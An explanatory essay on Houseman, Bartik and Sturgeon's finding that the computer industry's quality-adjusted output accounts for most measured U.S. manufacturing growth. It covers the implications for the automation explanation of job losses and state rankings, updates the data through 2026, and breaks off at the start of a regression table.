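# Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon on How the Computer Industry Distorts U.S. Manufacturing Statistics

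## How factory output is measured, and what the paper set out to correct

In *Measuring Manufacturing* (2015), Susan Houseman, Timothy Bartik and Timothy Sturgeon examine how official statistics measure the output of American factories. They argue that one industry, computers and electronic products ("the computer industry"), accounts for most of the growth in measured output, and that economists and officials have misread the total as a sign that manufacturing is healthy and that automation caused its job losses. The industry also makes semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and measuring instruments. Houseman and Bartik are economists at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, and Sturgeon was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Industrial Performance Center when the paper was written.

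### The jobs puzzle

After 2000, U.S. manufacturers cut more than five million jobs, over 30 percent of the sector's workforce. Factory employment fell in every state except Alaska, and by more than 20 percent in 40 states. Yet the sector's real value added, its contribution to GDP adjusted for price changes, grew at roughly the same rate as the whole economy, and faster outside recessions. If factories produce more than before with a third fewer workers, output per worker must have risen sharply, and automation is the obvious explanation.

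Behind that inference is a piece of accounting that Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, later wrote out. Labor productivity is real output per worker, so, in growth rates:

employment growth = real output growth − labor productivity growth

If real output grows equally fast in manufacturing and in the private sector as a whole, the difference in their job growth must equal the difference in their productivity growth. This is true by definition and doesn't show what caused the difference. Higher productivity should make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods should sell in larger quantities, which could save the jobs or even add some. Anyone who blames productivity for the job losses therefore also has to argue that buyers respond only weakly to lower prices.

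Robert Lawrence and Lawrence Edwards added exactly that in *US Employment Deindustrialization* (2013), a brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The economist Timothy Taylor laid out their arithmetic in *U.S. Manufacturing Output Steady, Jobs Slide* (2013), on his blog, Conversable Economist. Since 1960 the price of manufactured goods relative to services had fallen by about 2 percent a year, while the quantity of goods that Americans bought relative to services had risen by only 0.5 percent a year. Spending on goods relative to services therefore fell by about 1.5 percent a year, and the work of making them shrank too. Lawrence and Edwards granted that the trade deficit eliminated jobs, but they thought that factory employment would have declined at about the same rate without it. The usual comparison is with farming, where output rose sharply as the workforce shrank.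 Lawrence still made that comparison in an interview for EconoFact's *Can Manufacturing Still Provide Inclusive Growth* (2025).

David Chavern, chief operating officer of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said in 2013 that lost factory jobs had gone "mostly to a country called 'productivity'". The Executive Office of the President's report *A Framework for Revitalizing American Manufacturing* (2009) described factory workers as "victims of their sector's own success". Houseman and her co-authors quote that line, but the report also attributes the long decline to foreign competition and to a shift in household spending, in which goods fell from 67 percent of consumption in 1950 to 42 percent in 2008. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained in *Worse Than the Great Depression* (2012) that most economists, pundits and elected officials were "remarkably blasé"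 about the job losses because they attributed them to productivity.

Chavern and the White House spoke of productivity, and many readers took them to mean automation. Automation, which replaces workers with equipment, is one of several ways output per worker can rise. Much of Houseman and her co-authors' argument depends on this distinction.

### How the paper came about

Houseman came to the computer industry through her work on offshoring. She told the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's Joe Mahon in *Susan Houseman on measuring manufacturing productivity* (2012) that she suspected offshoring was distorting the output figures and wanted to know by how much. Her example was a carmaker that stops buying tires at home and buys them from Mexico at half the price. Price indexes track each supplier's prices over time, so they miss the saving from changing suppliers. The carmaker's tire bill halves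 but the index records no fall in price, so in the statistics, the firm appears to build the same car with two tires instead of four. This understates the firm's inputs and overstates its own contribution.

Houseman and three Federal Reserve economists estimated in *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (Houseman, Kurz and colleagues 2011) that this offshoring bias had inflated the growth of manufacturing's real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2007. They broke the sector into 19 industries, and a 2010 version of the study had already reported, as a side result, that one of them, the computer industry, accounted for most of the sector's growth in real value added and productivity. Houseman found that hardly anyone knew this, and that even some people who wrote about manufacturing professionally did not.

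Houseman devoted an article to the point in the Upjohn Institute's newsletter in July 2012, *The Debate over the State of U.S. Manufacturing*. She then wrote a longer treatment with Bartik and Sturgeon, issued as a working paper in February 2013 and revised in January 2014 (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon 2014). In 2015 it became a chapter of *Measuring Globalization*, a volume Houseman edited with Michael Mandel. The three separate their argument from the offshoring work, saying that the output figures would mislead people even if offshoring bias did not exist.

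### From dollars to real output

An industry's value added is its sales minus the goods and services it buys from other businesses. Value added measured at current prices is called nominal value added. It rises when prices do, even if factories ship no more goods, so statisticians divide it by a price index, called the deflator, to get real value added. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles most of the price indexes, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses them to calculate GDP by industry.

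There is little puzzle in nominal terms. Houseman's 2018 paper reports that manufacturing fell from 35 percent of private-sector jobs in 1953 to just under 10 percent in 2016, while its share of private-sector GDP fell from 33 percent to 13 percent. The sector appears to have kept up with the rest of the economy only after output is adjusted for price changes. Measured prices of manufactured goods must therefore have risen much more slowly than other prices, so the question is what drives the price indexes used in that adjustment.

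The effect can be large. Suppose a factory sells $100 million of equipment in each of two years, while the deflator for its products falls by 20 percent, from 100 to 80. Real output in the second year is $100 million divided by 0.8, or $125 million at first-year prices, so it has risen by 25 percent with no increase in sales revenue. If the factory employs the same number of people, its labor productivity has also risen by 25 percent. If the deflator kept falling at that rate for ten years and sales stayed flat, measured output would end up more than nine times as high.

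A deflator can fall like this even when no sticker price does, because the agencies adjust for quality. When a better product sells at the old price, they treat the improvement as a price cut. In Houseman's example, a new computer model has more speed and memory, and buyers would pay 15 percent more for it than for last year's model. A hundred of the new machines therefore count as 115 of the old. If the maker charges 15 percent more, the adjusted price stays the same and the extra revenue counts as extra output. If the maker keeps the old price, the adjusted price falls by about 13 percent, and dividing the unchanged revenue by the lower index also gives 115.

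It is hard to know that the improvement is worth 15 percent. Hedonic methods estimate that value from market data. A statistician collects the prices and specifications of many models and uses regression to estimate how much each feature, such as processor speed or memory, adds to the price. The statistician uses those feature prices to estimate what the new model would have cost a year earlier, and the index records only the difference between that estimate and the actual price. The economist Zvi Griliches developed the technique, and BEA began applying it to computers in the mid-1980s, after which computer deflators fell faster.

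The agencies treat some other products this way too. Since the 1960s BLS has adjusted new-car prices for changes between model years, using manufacturers' own estimates of what the improvements cost. Between 2000 and 2007 the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year while the motor industry's real value added grew by about 3.5 percent a year, a gap that Houseman attributes partly to quality adjustment and partly to offshoring and restructuring. In most industries the adjustment has had little effect on the national totals, but for computers and chips the effect is large. From 1997 to 2011 the BLS producer price index fell by 28 percent a year for desktop computers and workstations, 36 percent for portable computers and 52 percent for microprocessors. If prices fell by 52 percent a year, a chipmaker with flat dollar sales would more than double its real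 output every year.

### The dispute of the 1980s

Economists had disputed these figures before. In the 1980s, too, manufacturing held its share of real output while a large trade deficit opened up, and official output per hour in the sector grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1979 to 1988. The economist Lawrence Mishel objected that the data overstated the sector's growth, in part because BEA left most import prices out of the deflators for factories' inputs, a point that BEA accepted. By his estimate, real value added grew by 0.91 percent a year between 1979 and 1985, against an official 2.04 percent. Edward Denison objected to the new computer price index, which he calculated had raised growth in manufacturing output per hour from 2.46 to 3.48 percent a year between 1979 and 1986. He wanted to measure capital goods by the labor that went into them, so that the benefit of better technology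 would appear in the output of final goods. BEA rejected his view in 1989. Robert Lawrence, who would later write with Edwards, reviewed the dispute in *Issues in Measurement and International Comparison of Output Growth in Manufacturing* (1991). He concluded that, computer prices aside, nobody had proved a serious overstatement, but he warned that the estimates called for great caution.

### What the authors claim

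Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon make three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The computer industry accounted for only 10 to 13 percent of manufacturing's value added between 1997 and 2007, but excluding it reduces the sector's real growth over that decade by about two-thirds. Anyone can check this calculation with BEA's tables.

The growth of that industry reflects better products rather than a vast increase in the number of computers and chips shipped by American plants. Engineers packed more circuitry into each chip and improved the designs, and the price deflators counted these improvements as additional output. Houseman and colleagues acknowledge that such designs also require changes on the factory floor, but they point out that companies had automated computer and semiconductor production decades earlier, so few workers remained for new machines to replace. Counting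 a new computer as several older ones does not mean that it takes fewer people to build. This claim is about how the industry works, so it cannot be confirmed or refuted from GDP tables alone.

People therefore misread the total in two ways. Some take it as a sign that manufacturing in general is thriving, or that the United States is a strong place to manufacture. Others take it as evidence that automation destroyed manufacturing jobs. The first reading is wrong because one industry raises the sector-wide average so much that it no longer describes most of the sector. The second is wrong for the same reason, and also because the computer industry's measured productivity growth reflects improvements in its products rather than the replacement of assemblers with robots. If robots had produced that growth, the figures would describe automation in the computer industry, but they still wouldn't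 represent other factories.

Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon conclude only that strong growth in the aggregate output and productivity figures is not, by itself, evidence that automation caused the job losses. This removes a popular argument for the automation explanation, but machines may still have displaced workers in other industries. Establishing or ruling that out would take separate research.

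Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon also do not call quality adjustment an error, though some sympathetic readers have thought they did. Kenneth Thomas, blogging about the newsletter article in *Is the Growth of Manufacturing Production a Mirage?* (2012), reported Houseman as arguing that the productivity gains were a mirage. That goes too far, at least for the computer industry, because buyers do get a more powerful machine for their money. In 2018 Houseman wrote that the agencies "are correct to adjust prices for improvements in product quality". Unlike Denison, who wanted a different way of measuring computers, she and her co-authors mainly ask the agencies to keep publishing the total and to publish next to it the figures for manufacturing without the computer industry. They also ask for more research into whether the price indexes are accurate.

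## What the national and state accounts show without the computer industry

### Taking one industry out of the total

BEA publishes real value added for manufacturing and for each industry in it, but subtracting the computer industry's figure from the total gives the wrong answer for the rest of manufacturing. Statisticians have to value real output at some year's prices, and the choice of year matters a great deal when an industry's prices are falling very fast. Suppose computers make up 12 percent of a sector's nominal value added at both the start and the end of a decade, and grow by 22 percent a year while everything else grows by 1.2 percent. These are roughly the American figures for 1997 to 2007. At first-year prices, when computing power was expensive, the sector grows by 6.4 percent a year. At last-year prices, the same output grows by only 2.3 percent a year.

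In the late 1990s BEA switched to chained indexes, which update the price weights every year and link the annual growth rates together. This removes the dependence on a single base year, but Houseman points out that chained figures are harder to work with. The industries' chained-dollar figures generally don't add up to the sector's, so output for manufacturing without computers can't be calculated by subtracting the computer industry's figure from the total.

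Houseman and colleagues worked with growth rates instead, using an approximation called the Törnqvist formula:

ln(Qₜ / Qₜ₋₁) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ,ₜ × ln(qᵢ,ₜ / qᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here Q is the sector's real value added in year t, q is the real value added of industry i, and w is that industry's share of the sector's nominal value added, averaged over the two years. The shares sum to one. Changes in the natural logarithm (ln) can be added across years, and small ones nearly equal ordinary percentage changes. The sector's growth is therefore roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of nominal value added. Leaving out an industry means dropping its term and rescaling the other shares so that they again sum to one.

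With the figures above, 22 percent growth is 19.9 percent in log terms, and 1.2 percent stays at about 1.2:

0.12 × 19.9 + 0.88 × 1.2 ≈ 2.4 + 1.1 ≈ 3.5 percent a year

The published rate was 3.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent from this simplified calculation. An exact match would be a coincidence, because the industry's share moved between 10 and 13 percent over the decade and the full calculation treats each year separately. Computers account for about 2.4 of the 3.5 points, or more than two-thirds of the sector's growth, but only about an eighth of its value added.

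At 22 percent a year, the computer industry's real output rises about sevenfold in a decade. If its share of manufacturing's dollar output hardly changes over that time, its prices must have fallen by about 85 percent relative to those of other factory goods. The industry's exceptional growth comes from the price index used to adjust its sales, and isn't visible in the dollar figures alone.

### The nation and the states

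From 1997 to 2007, real value added grew by 3.6 percent a year in manufacturing and 2.9 percent in the whole economy. When Houseman and colleagues left out the computer industry, manufacturing grew by 1.2 percent a year, less than half the rate of the whole economy. After computers, the fastest-growing manufacturing industry was petroleum and coal products, at less than 5 percent a year, and seven industries shrank. Leaving out computers also reduced total factor productivity growth in manufacturing by almost half.

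The paper's second period runs from the business-cycle peak of 2000 to 2011, so it includes two recessions, which hit factories harder than most businesses. Manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year, slightly slower than the economy's 1.7 percent. Excluding the computer industry, manufacturing's real value added was about 5 percent lower in 2011 than in 2000.

In most states, too, manufacturing output rose while employment fell. Between 1997 and 2007, real manufacturing value added fell in only four states and more than doubled in seven, yet factory employment grew in just four. Leaving out computers cuts the growth rate of value added by more than half in 28 states and the District of Columbia, and by at least a quarter in all but ten states. In ten states and the District, output in the rest of manufacturing fell.

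| State | Growth, all manufacturing (% a year) | Growth without computers (% a year) | Rank, all manufacturing | Rank without computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 25 |
| Idaho | 12.8 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Arizona | 8.7 | 2.4 | 4 | 14 |
| Massachusetts | 6.3 | −0.3 | 9 | 43 |
| Colorado | 5.9 | 1.0 | 10 | 27 |
| New Mexico | 5.4 | −1.4 | 11 | 49 |

Official figures show that Oregon's real manufacturing output more than quadrupled in ten years. Without computers and chips, it grew about 12 percent. States with little computer manufacturing rank higher in output growth when the industry is excluded, with Wyoming rising from 14th to 2nd and Michigan from 40th to 26th.

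The state results come from the same accounts as the national ones, so they don't confirm them independently. But they show how total manufacturing growth can mislead state officials, who use it to judge how well their factories compete with those of other states. A state's rank mostly reflected whether it had large computer and chip plants. Even those states may not have deserved the credit, since engineers in another state may have designed the better chips.

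### The longer record

The chapter compares manufacturing without computers with an economy that still includes them, which makes manufacturing's relative growth look slightly weaker. In her 2018 paper, Houseman removed the computer industry from both and extended the comparison back to 1947. Removing it makes little difference until 1979, with manufacturing growing at 99 percent of the private sector's rate with computers and 94 percent without. For 1979 to 2000, removing computers lowers the figure from 97 percent to 45 percent, and for 2000 to 2016 it lowers the figure from 63 percent to 12 percent. In the last period, manufacturing without computers grew by about 0.2 percent a year.

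From 1977 to 2016, real output excluding the computer industry rose by 45 percent in manufacturing and by 169 percent in the private sector. Real output in the computer industry rose by 19,257 percent.

The computer industry added less to measured manufacturing growth after 2007 because its price index fell more slowly. Published manufacturing output was about the same in 2016 as in 2007, while private-sector output was 11 percent higher. Excluding computers, factory output fell by more than 6 percent over those nine years.

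Houseman also compared the price indexes directly and found that, without computers, prices in manufacturing and in the private sector followed similar trends, with noticeable gaps only in some years, chiefly in the early 1980s and early 2000s. The comparison with farming depends on factory goods becoming much cheaper, but outside computers, American factories' prices did not fall far behind other prices. Lawrence and Edwards compared the prices of goods and services that Americans bought, including imports, so their trend and Houseman's can both be right.

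### How much of the jobs gap productivity accounts for

The accounting identity behind the automation argument holds for manufacturing and for the private sector alike. Subtracting one from the other gives:

private sector's lead in job growth = its lead in output growth + manufacturing's lead in productivity growth

Between 1977 and 2016, private-sector employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than manufacturing employment. In the published data, manufacturing's slower output growth accounts for about 0.4 points of that gap and its faster productivity growth for about 2.1, or 85 percent. When Houseman excluded the computer industry from both the manufacturing and the private-sector figures, the gap was 2.6 points. Output growth then accounted for about 1.6 points and productivity growth for 1.0, or 39 percent. In a similar calculation for 1987 to 2011, Martin Baily and Barry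 Bosworth had found that manufacturing had virtually no lead in productivity growth outside computers.

| Period | Gap in job growth, published data (points a year) | Productivity's share, published data | Productivity's share without computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | 2.9 | 81% | 52% |
| 1989–2000 | 2.2 | 114% | 19% |
| 2000–2007 | 3.7 | 104% | 75% |
| 2007–2016 | 1.9 | 33% | −2% |
| 1977–2016 | 2.5 | 85% | 39% |

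A share can exceed 100 percent because published manufacturing output grew faster than private-sector output in two of the periods. In those periods, productivity has to account for slightly more than the whole gap.

Houseman does not treat the lower percentages as the true contribution of productivity. Factory output may have grown slowly because demand was weak or because imports displaced domestic goods, and the identity cannot be used to tell which. She argues that the 85 percent figure people cited as evidence depended mostly on one industry.

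The identity produces stranger results when analysts apply it to individual industries. Hicks and Devaraj of Ball State University did this in a widely cited 2017 report and concluded that productivity growth had left 3.9 million jobs unfilled in the computer industry between 2000 and 2010. That is more than five times the number of jobs the industry lost, and Houseman calls the claim "absurd". The calculation asks how many workers it would take to make the output of 2010 at the productivity of 2000. If one 2010 computer counts as several older ones, the answer includes workers to build extra computers that no one would have made.

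Houseman, Kurz and colleagues estimated that offshoring bias adds 0.2 to 0.5 points a year to published manufacturing growth. Correcting for it would lower the published rate from 3.6 percent to between 3.1 and 3.4 percent, a much smaller change than leaving out computers makes. The bias is an error in the accounts, whereas the 1.2 percent figure comes from the accounts as published, with the computer industry left out. If the bias were the same size in the remaining industries, their growth would fall from 1.2 percent to between 0.7 and 1.0 percent, but the estimate is for manufacturing as a whole and the bias may not be spread evenly.

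### Is it fair to drop the fastest industry?

Leaving out the computer industry lowers manufacturing growth by 2.4 percentage points, from 3.6 percent a year. Dropping the fastest-growing member of any group lowers the group's average, so the size of this fall should be compared with the effect of leaving out another industry. Even if petroleum and coal products, the second-fastest-growing industry, had grown by 5 percent a year and been as large as the computer industry, leaving it out would lower manufacturing growth by only about 0.2 points. Leaving out computers also makes little difference to the figures before 1979.

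The 1.2 percent growth rate covers manufacturing outside the computer industry, which is 87 to 90 percent of the sector, and it averages industries that grew with industries that shrank. It is not a corrected rate for all manufacturing, because computers are factory products too. The 3.6 percent rate is still the right one for measuring how much American factories added to real GDP, but not for judging whether growth was widespread.

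### The collapse after 2000

Houseman's own figures pose a harder problem for the argument. Excluding the computer industry, manufacturing output grew by about 1.4 percent a year both from 1979 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2007. Employment fell by 7.4 percent in the 1980s and 4 percent in the 1990s, and the 1990s decline disappears if one counts the temporary agency workers manufacturers used in place of their own staff. But from 2000 to 2007, employment fell by 20 percent.

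If output growth stayed the same while employment collapsed, growth in output per worker must have sped up. It was roughly 2 percent a year before 2000 and 4.6 percent after, though these estimates use job counts that include computer workers. This faster growth is why productivity still accounts for 75 percent of the jobs gap in 2000–2007 when computers are left out. Slow output growth outside computers helps explain why manufacturing's share of employment shrank over four decades, but not the timing of the job losses.

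Mother Jones' *Did Manufacturing Collapse In the Aughts?* objected to Houseman that leaving out computers hardly requires special calculations, because the Federal Reserve already publishes such a series. Its *Industrial Production* data include an index of manufacturing without computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, a somewhat narrower exclusion than the whole computer industry. Output on that index grew about a third more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1990s, while manufacturing productivity grew about 75 percent faster. The columnist attributed the slower output growth to China and the faster productivity growth to automation, guessed from the slopes that automation caused 60 percent of the job losses and China 40 percent, and invited better estimates.

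The column is right that both things happened, but the 60–40 split depends on treating faster productivity growth as automation. Houseman uses Thomas Holmes's study of the furniture industry to show how imports can also raise measured productivity. Making wooden bedroom and dining furniture takes a lot of skilled handwork. When Asian imports surged, most of the large American plants closed between 1997 and 2007, and employment halved. Makers of upholstered furniture survived better, partly by having fabric cut and sewn in China and shipped back in kits for American workers to fill with frames and foam. One large surviving plant, classed in the statistics as a wooden furniture maker, imported all of its wooden furniture from China. When the labor-intensive work in an industry like this moves abroad, output per worker rises even without new machines.

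Houseman's other answer is that growth slowed in most industries after 2000, and in some it turned negative. The overall rate stayed at 1.4 percent because transportation equipment and, to a lesser degree, chemicals made up the difference. Transportation equipment includes motor vehicles, whose real value added rose even as the number produced fell. She attributes this partly to quality adjustment, so part of the steady growth may reflect a milder form of the measurement problem in computers. How far the 1.4 percent would fall if vehicles were measured differently remains open. She grants that automation "may well have contributed" to job losses in the auto industry. To explain the collapse in manufacturing employment, she has to rely on research into trade and automation.

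### Output and jobs up to 2026

The Federal Reserve's production index and BEA's gross output figures are more current than the studies above, but they measure gross output rather than value added. Gross output counts everything factories produce, without subtracting what they buy from others. Ryan Decker (2026), in *Measuring the industrial sector at the Federal Reserve Board*, shows that manufacturing's value added has grown faster than its gross output, so flat gross output needn't mean flat value added.

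Manufacturing looks weak since 2017 even with computers included. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Output by Industry* (2026) put durable-goods manufacturing, the half of the sector that includes computers, at 99.8 in the last quarter of 2025, on an index where 2017 is 100. The Federal Reserve Board's *Industrial Production* (2026) put non-energy industry excluding computers, communications equipment and semiconductors at 95.6 in February 2026 on the same base, before seasonal adjustment. According to Decker, durable goods were still only close to their peak from before the 2008 financial crisis, and nondurable goods had never recovered.

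Vittoria Dicandia's *Trends in Manufacturing in the United States* (2026) finds that productivity growth in manufacturing has slowed while the sector's share of employment has kept declining, mainly because fewer workers enter it. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *US Manufacturing Jobs* (2026), describes the number of factory jobs as more or less flat since about 2010. The automation explanation was meant to account for fast-rising output per worker, but output per worker has not risen fast in recent years.

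Output then picked up. Greg Ip (2026) reported in April, in *America Is in the Middle of a Stealth Manufacturing Boom*, that production had risen 2.3 percent since January 2025 while factories had cut about 100,000 jobs. He credited demand rather than tariffs, as did the Cato Institute's *American Manufacturing Is Surging* in August. Computer and electronic output rose 7.7 percent in 2025, far below the 22 percent a year of the earlier boom. But if the industry still accounts for about 13 percent of manufacturing value added, as it did in Houseman's 2018 paper, it would add about one percentage point to the sector's growth.

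The White House presented the recovery as proof that its economic program was working, and in October 2026 its Council of Economic Advisers published a report on the state of manufacturing. Menzie Chinn (2026) answered in November with new data in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*. The Federal Reserve had just made its annual revision, which lowered the estimated rise in factory output since January 2025 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent. Such revisions are routine. Some of the Federal Reserve's monthly estimates rely on stand-ins such as hours worked, and its staff later align them with fuller surveys of what factories produced.

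The job figures are unsettled too. EconoTimes' *White House Says U.S. Manufacturing Added 72,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026) reported the administration's count in early November. An earlier Econbrowser post by Chinn, *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026), had pointed out a preliminary downward revision of the official employment data, though Goldman Sachs expected the final revision to be smaller.

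Chinn's revised 2.6 percent is for manufacturing as a whole and doesn't show how widely the growth is spread. In *U.S. manufacturing's rebound is lopsided*, Courtenay Brown (2026) reported that industries supplying the boom in AI and energy investment drove the recovery. She cited an analysis by Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, which found that a group of advanced industries with 38 percent of factory employment added 56,000 jobs in the 12 months to September, while the rest of manufacturing lost 16,000. The group is much broader than the computer industry and includes chemicals, machinery and transportation equipment. But computers and electronics was one of only two large industries in which purchasing managers reported rising employment in September. In the boom before 2007, the same industry had cut jobs faster than the rest of manufacturing while its measured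 output soared.

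## Where computers and chips are made, and how output relates to jobs

By the time Houseman and colleagues wrote their chapter, American makers of computers and electronics had cut 39 percent of their 1997 jobs, compared with 30 percent in manufacturing as a whole. Since the industry's real output grew 22 percent a year, these cuts could suggest that it was so successful it needed fewer workers. To check whether the United States was succeeding as a place to make these products, Houseman and colleagues gathered counts of machines, plant capacity, and sales and trade in current dollars, none of which depend on price indexes.

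Computers and semiconductors accounted for most of the growth in manufacturing's real output, but from 2002 to 2011 they made up only 2 to 3 percent of the sector's shipments by dollar value. Chip shipments were roughly flat until the 2008 recession, fell, and then grew strongly from 2009. Computer shipments were flat until 2008 and then dropped steeply.

### The American share of world production

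The production figures below come from two market research firms, IDC for computers and IHS for chip plants. The export figures come from the United Nations' trade database. A plant's chip capacity is the number of wafers it can process in a month. Wafers are the silicon discs on which plants print circuits.

| American share of the world total | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers assembled | 12% (2001) | about 5% (2012) |
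| Personal computer exports | 6.5% (2002) | 1.7% (2012) |
| Server exports | about 15% (2002) | about 13% (2012) |
| Chip exports | 16.3% (2002) | 5.5% (2012) |
| Chip-making capacity, all types | 19% (2000) | 13% (2013) |
| Memory chips | 15.5% (2000) | 8.9% (2013) |
| Logic chips, all makers | 12.8% (2000) | 9.9% (2013) |
| Logic chips, firms making their own designs | 18.4% (2000) | 22.5% (2013) |

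According to IDC, American personal computer plants mainly filled orders from governments and schools that required domestic content. Some also did last-minute assembly of desktops, fitting processors, memory and disk drives into mostly built machines. The industry called these "screwdriver plants". Laptops came almost entirely from Asia, so American plants lost business partly because buyers switched away from desktops. China's share of world personal computer exports rose from 12.4 to 76.6 percent in ten years, and by 2012 the United States had a $38.3 billion trade deficit in these machines. The United States did better in servers, the machines that run websites and company networks. Its exports rose from $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion, although imports more than quadrupled as companies built data centers.

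The evidence for chips is more mixed. The American share of wafer capacity fell even though American capacity grew by 4.2 percent a year, or about 73 percent in total, because Taiwan's grew by 11.3 percent a year and China's, from almost nothing, by 23.8 percent. American wafer capacity, which doesn't account for how much circuitry each wafer holds, also grew far more slowly than the industry's real output. The periods differ and capacity isn't production, but the gap fits the argument that most of the measured growth came from better chips rather than more of them.

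Logic chips, which include the processors in computers, are the hardest to design and sell for the highest prices. Some companies, such as Intel, make the logic chips they design, and the share of their capacity in the United States rose. But many newer companies, such as Qualcomm, only design chips and pay contract manufacturers called foundries to make them. Foundries' share of the world's logic capacity rose from 41 to 65 percent, and only about 3 percent of foundry capacity was in the United States in 2013. Houseman and colleagues conclude that the country had lost much of its competitiveness as a place to make these products. Their conclusion is convincing for personal computers and memory, but less so for microprocessors, whose price index fell by 52 percent a year and which Intel still made largely in the United States.

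American chip exports fell in dollar terms too, from $26.3 billion to $20.5 billion. Imports hardly grew, because chips are useful only as components, and by then companies assembled most of the finished products abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* put the American share of global chip-making capacity at 10 percent in 2022, although American companies earned just over half of the world's chip revenue.

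### Why a better computer need not take fewer workers

Suppose a plant with 100 workers assembles 1,000 computers a week. If buyers value next year's model 15 percent more and the price stays the same, measured output per worker rises 15 percent, and the plant still needs 100 workers. If the owner instead installs machines that let 87 workers assemble the same 1,000 computers, output per worker also rises 15 percent, but 13 people lose their jobs. The two cases look the same in labor productivity figures.

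Houseman and colleagues argue that computers and chips mostly resemble the first case, because companies had automated production decades earlier. They also cite a 2012 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, which attributed all of the industry's large-scale net job losses to offshoring.

Houseman and colleagues acknowledge that the denser circuits behind much of the growth came from advances in manufacturing as well as design. The effect on jobs depends on whether new equipment puts more circuitry on each wafer or lets fewer people process a wafer. The chapter gives no figures for workers per wafer or per computer, so it can't show how much of each occurred.

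The claim about early automation also fits chip plants better than computer assembly. The work in a screwdriver plant sounds manual, and if machines had already taken over assembly, low wages would have been a weaker reason to move it abroad. Automation still wouldn't explain the loss of American assembly jobs if companies moved the work to China, because those jobs would have gone to workers there.

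Better products could still reduce employment indirectly. If a company needs a fixed amount of computing power and one new server does the work of three old ones, it will buy fewer servers, and the plants that build them will need fewer workers. Houseman and colleagues allow for this, saying only that such productivity growth does not cause job losses "in and of itself". But demand for computers was not fixed. World exports of personal computers rose from $28.3 billion in 2002 to $153.1 billion in 2012, even as each machine became more powerful.

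### The 3.9 million unfilled jobs

The Ball State University report that Houseman criticized treats all productivity growth as labor saved. She was responding to the 2017 version, but the figures also appear in an earlier edition, Hicks and Devaraj (2015), *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*. Between 2000 and 2010, real output per worker in the computer industry rose by 350 percent. The industry employed 1.12 million people in 2010, so at the productivity of 2000 it would have needed 4.5 times as many, or 5.04 million, to produce the same output. Hicks and Devaraj list the difference, 3.92 million, as jobs "not filled due to productivity". The industry had employed only about 1.8 million people in 2000, and it lost 694,000 jobs over the decade. Their figure for computers almost exactly equals their total for the other 18 manufacturing industries.

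Hicks and Devaraj call the calculation an illustration and warn that these jobs were not actually lost to productivity, because consumers would have bought less without the productivity growth. The warning is fair, but it doesn't answer Houseman's objection that the extra output consists largely of better machines rather than more machines.

Hicks and Devaraj's best-known claim, that productivity accounts for almost 88 percent of the jobs lost in manufacturing, comes from a separate calculation that divides the losses among trade, domestic demand and productivity. Leaving out computers would not be enough to correct that calculation. In furniture, output per worker rose by only 5.6 percent over the decade while employment fell by 46 percent, yet they attribute 81 percent of the job losses to productivity. In their table of unfilled jobs, productivity accounts for 22,000 furniture jobs, or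 about 7 percent of the 328,000 that the industry lost.

The economist Douglas Campbell (2017) objected to the starting date Hicks and Devaraj used in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*. He pointed out that the same calculation for 1987 to 2000 would show that factory employment would have grown by 60 percent without productivity growth. Productivity had been rising for years without a collapse in employment, and a calculation that begins in 2000 can't explain what changed then.

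### Who should get credit for the research?

Houseman and colleagues ask whether closing a computer assembly plant should reduce measured manufacturing growth ten times as much as closing a car plant of similar size, particularly if the research behind the computers stays in the United States. The official figures can produce this result because they attribute improvements in a product to the industry that manufactures it. This made little difference when a company designed and built its products in the same country. Now an American company can design a chip in California and have it made in Taiwan. If it moves production from Oregon to Taiwan, the figures for American manufacturing no longer include growth from later improvements to the chip, even if the same American engineers make them.

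Factories do deserve some of the credit when they learn to print denser circuits. BEA also adjusts the prices of the parts an industry buys, so if those price indexes are accurate, a computer assembler shouldn't get credit for a better processor it bought from a chipmaker. The factory's contribution is harder to separate when the design comes from another part of the same company.

Federal agencies usually class companies that design goods but contract out production under wholesale trade or research. A proposal to count them as manufacturers was due to take effect in 2017, but the agencies postponed it indefinitely. Houseman and colleagues see merit in the idea but warn that it would significantly raise measured output in computers and semiconductors without adding factories. They want separate figures for these companies if the agencies adopt it. They propose no method for dividing the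 gains between research and production, a larger question that they say needs more study.

### Output and jobs across the states

When demand for a state's products rises, its factories should produce more and hire more people. Houseman and colleagues tested whether the official figures show this, using data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1997 to 2007:

employment growth = α + β × output growth + error

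Both growth rates are changes in logarithms, so β is roughly the percentage by which employment rises when output rises by 1 percent. If factories expand without changing how they work, β should be about 1.

A simple regression can't isolate the effect of demand, because output and employment also affect each other in other ways. If a state's population grows fast, its industries may expand because more workers are available, which strengthens the link between output and jobs. If its factories become more efficient, they may produce more with fewer people, which weakens the link.

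To get around this, the three used an instrument, a variable meant to change a state's output only through national demand. For each state they calculated:

predicted output growth = Σᵢ (industry i's share of the state's manufacturing) × (industry i's national growth)

The instrument is how fast the state's output would have grown if each of its industries had kept its share of the national market. Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon then estimated how employment responded to the part of output growth that the instrument predicts. Bartik discussed this instrument in a 1991 book, and economists often call it a Bartik instrument.

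The table gives their estimates of β, with standard errors in parentheses. The smaller sample leaves out Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, which have very small manufacturing sectors.

| Sample and method | All manufacturing | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
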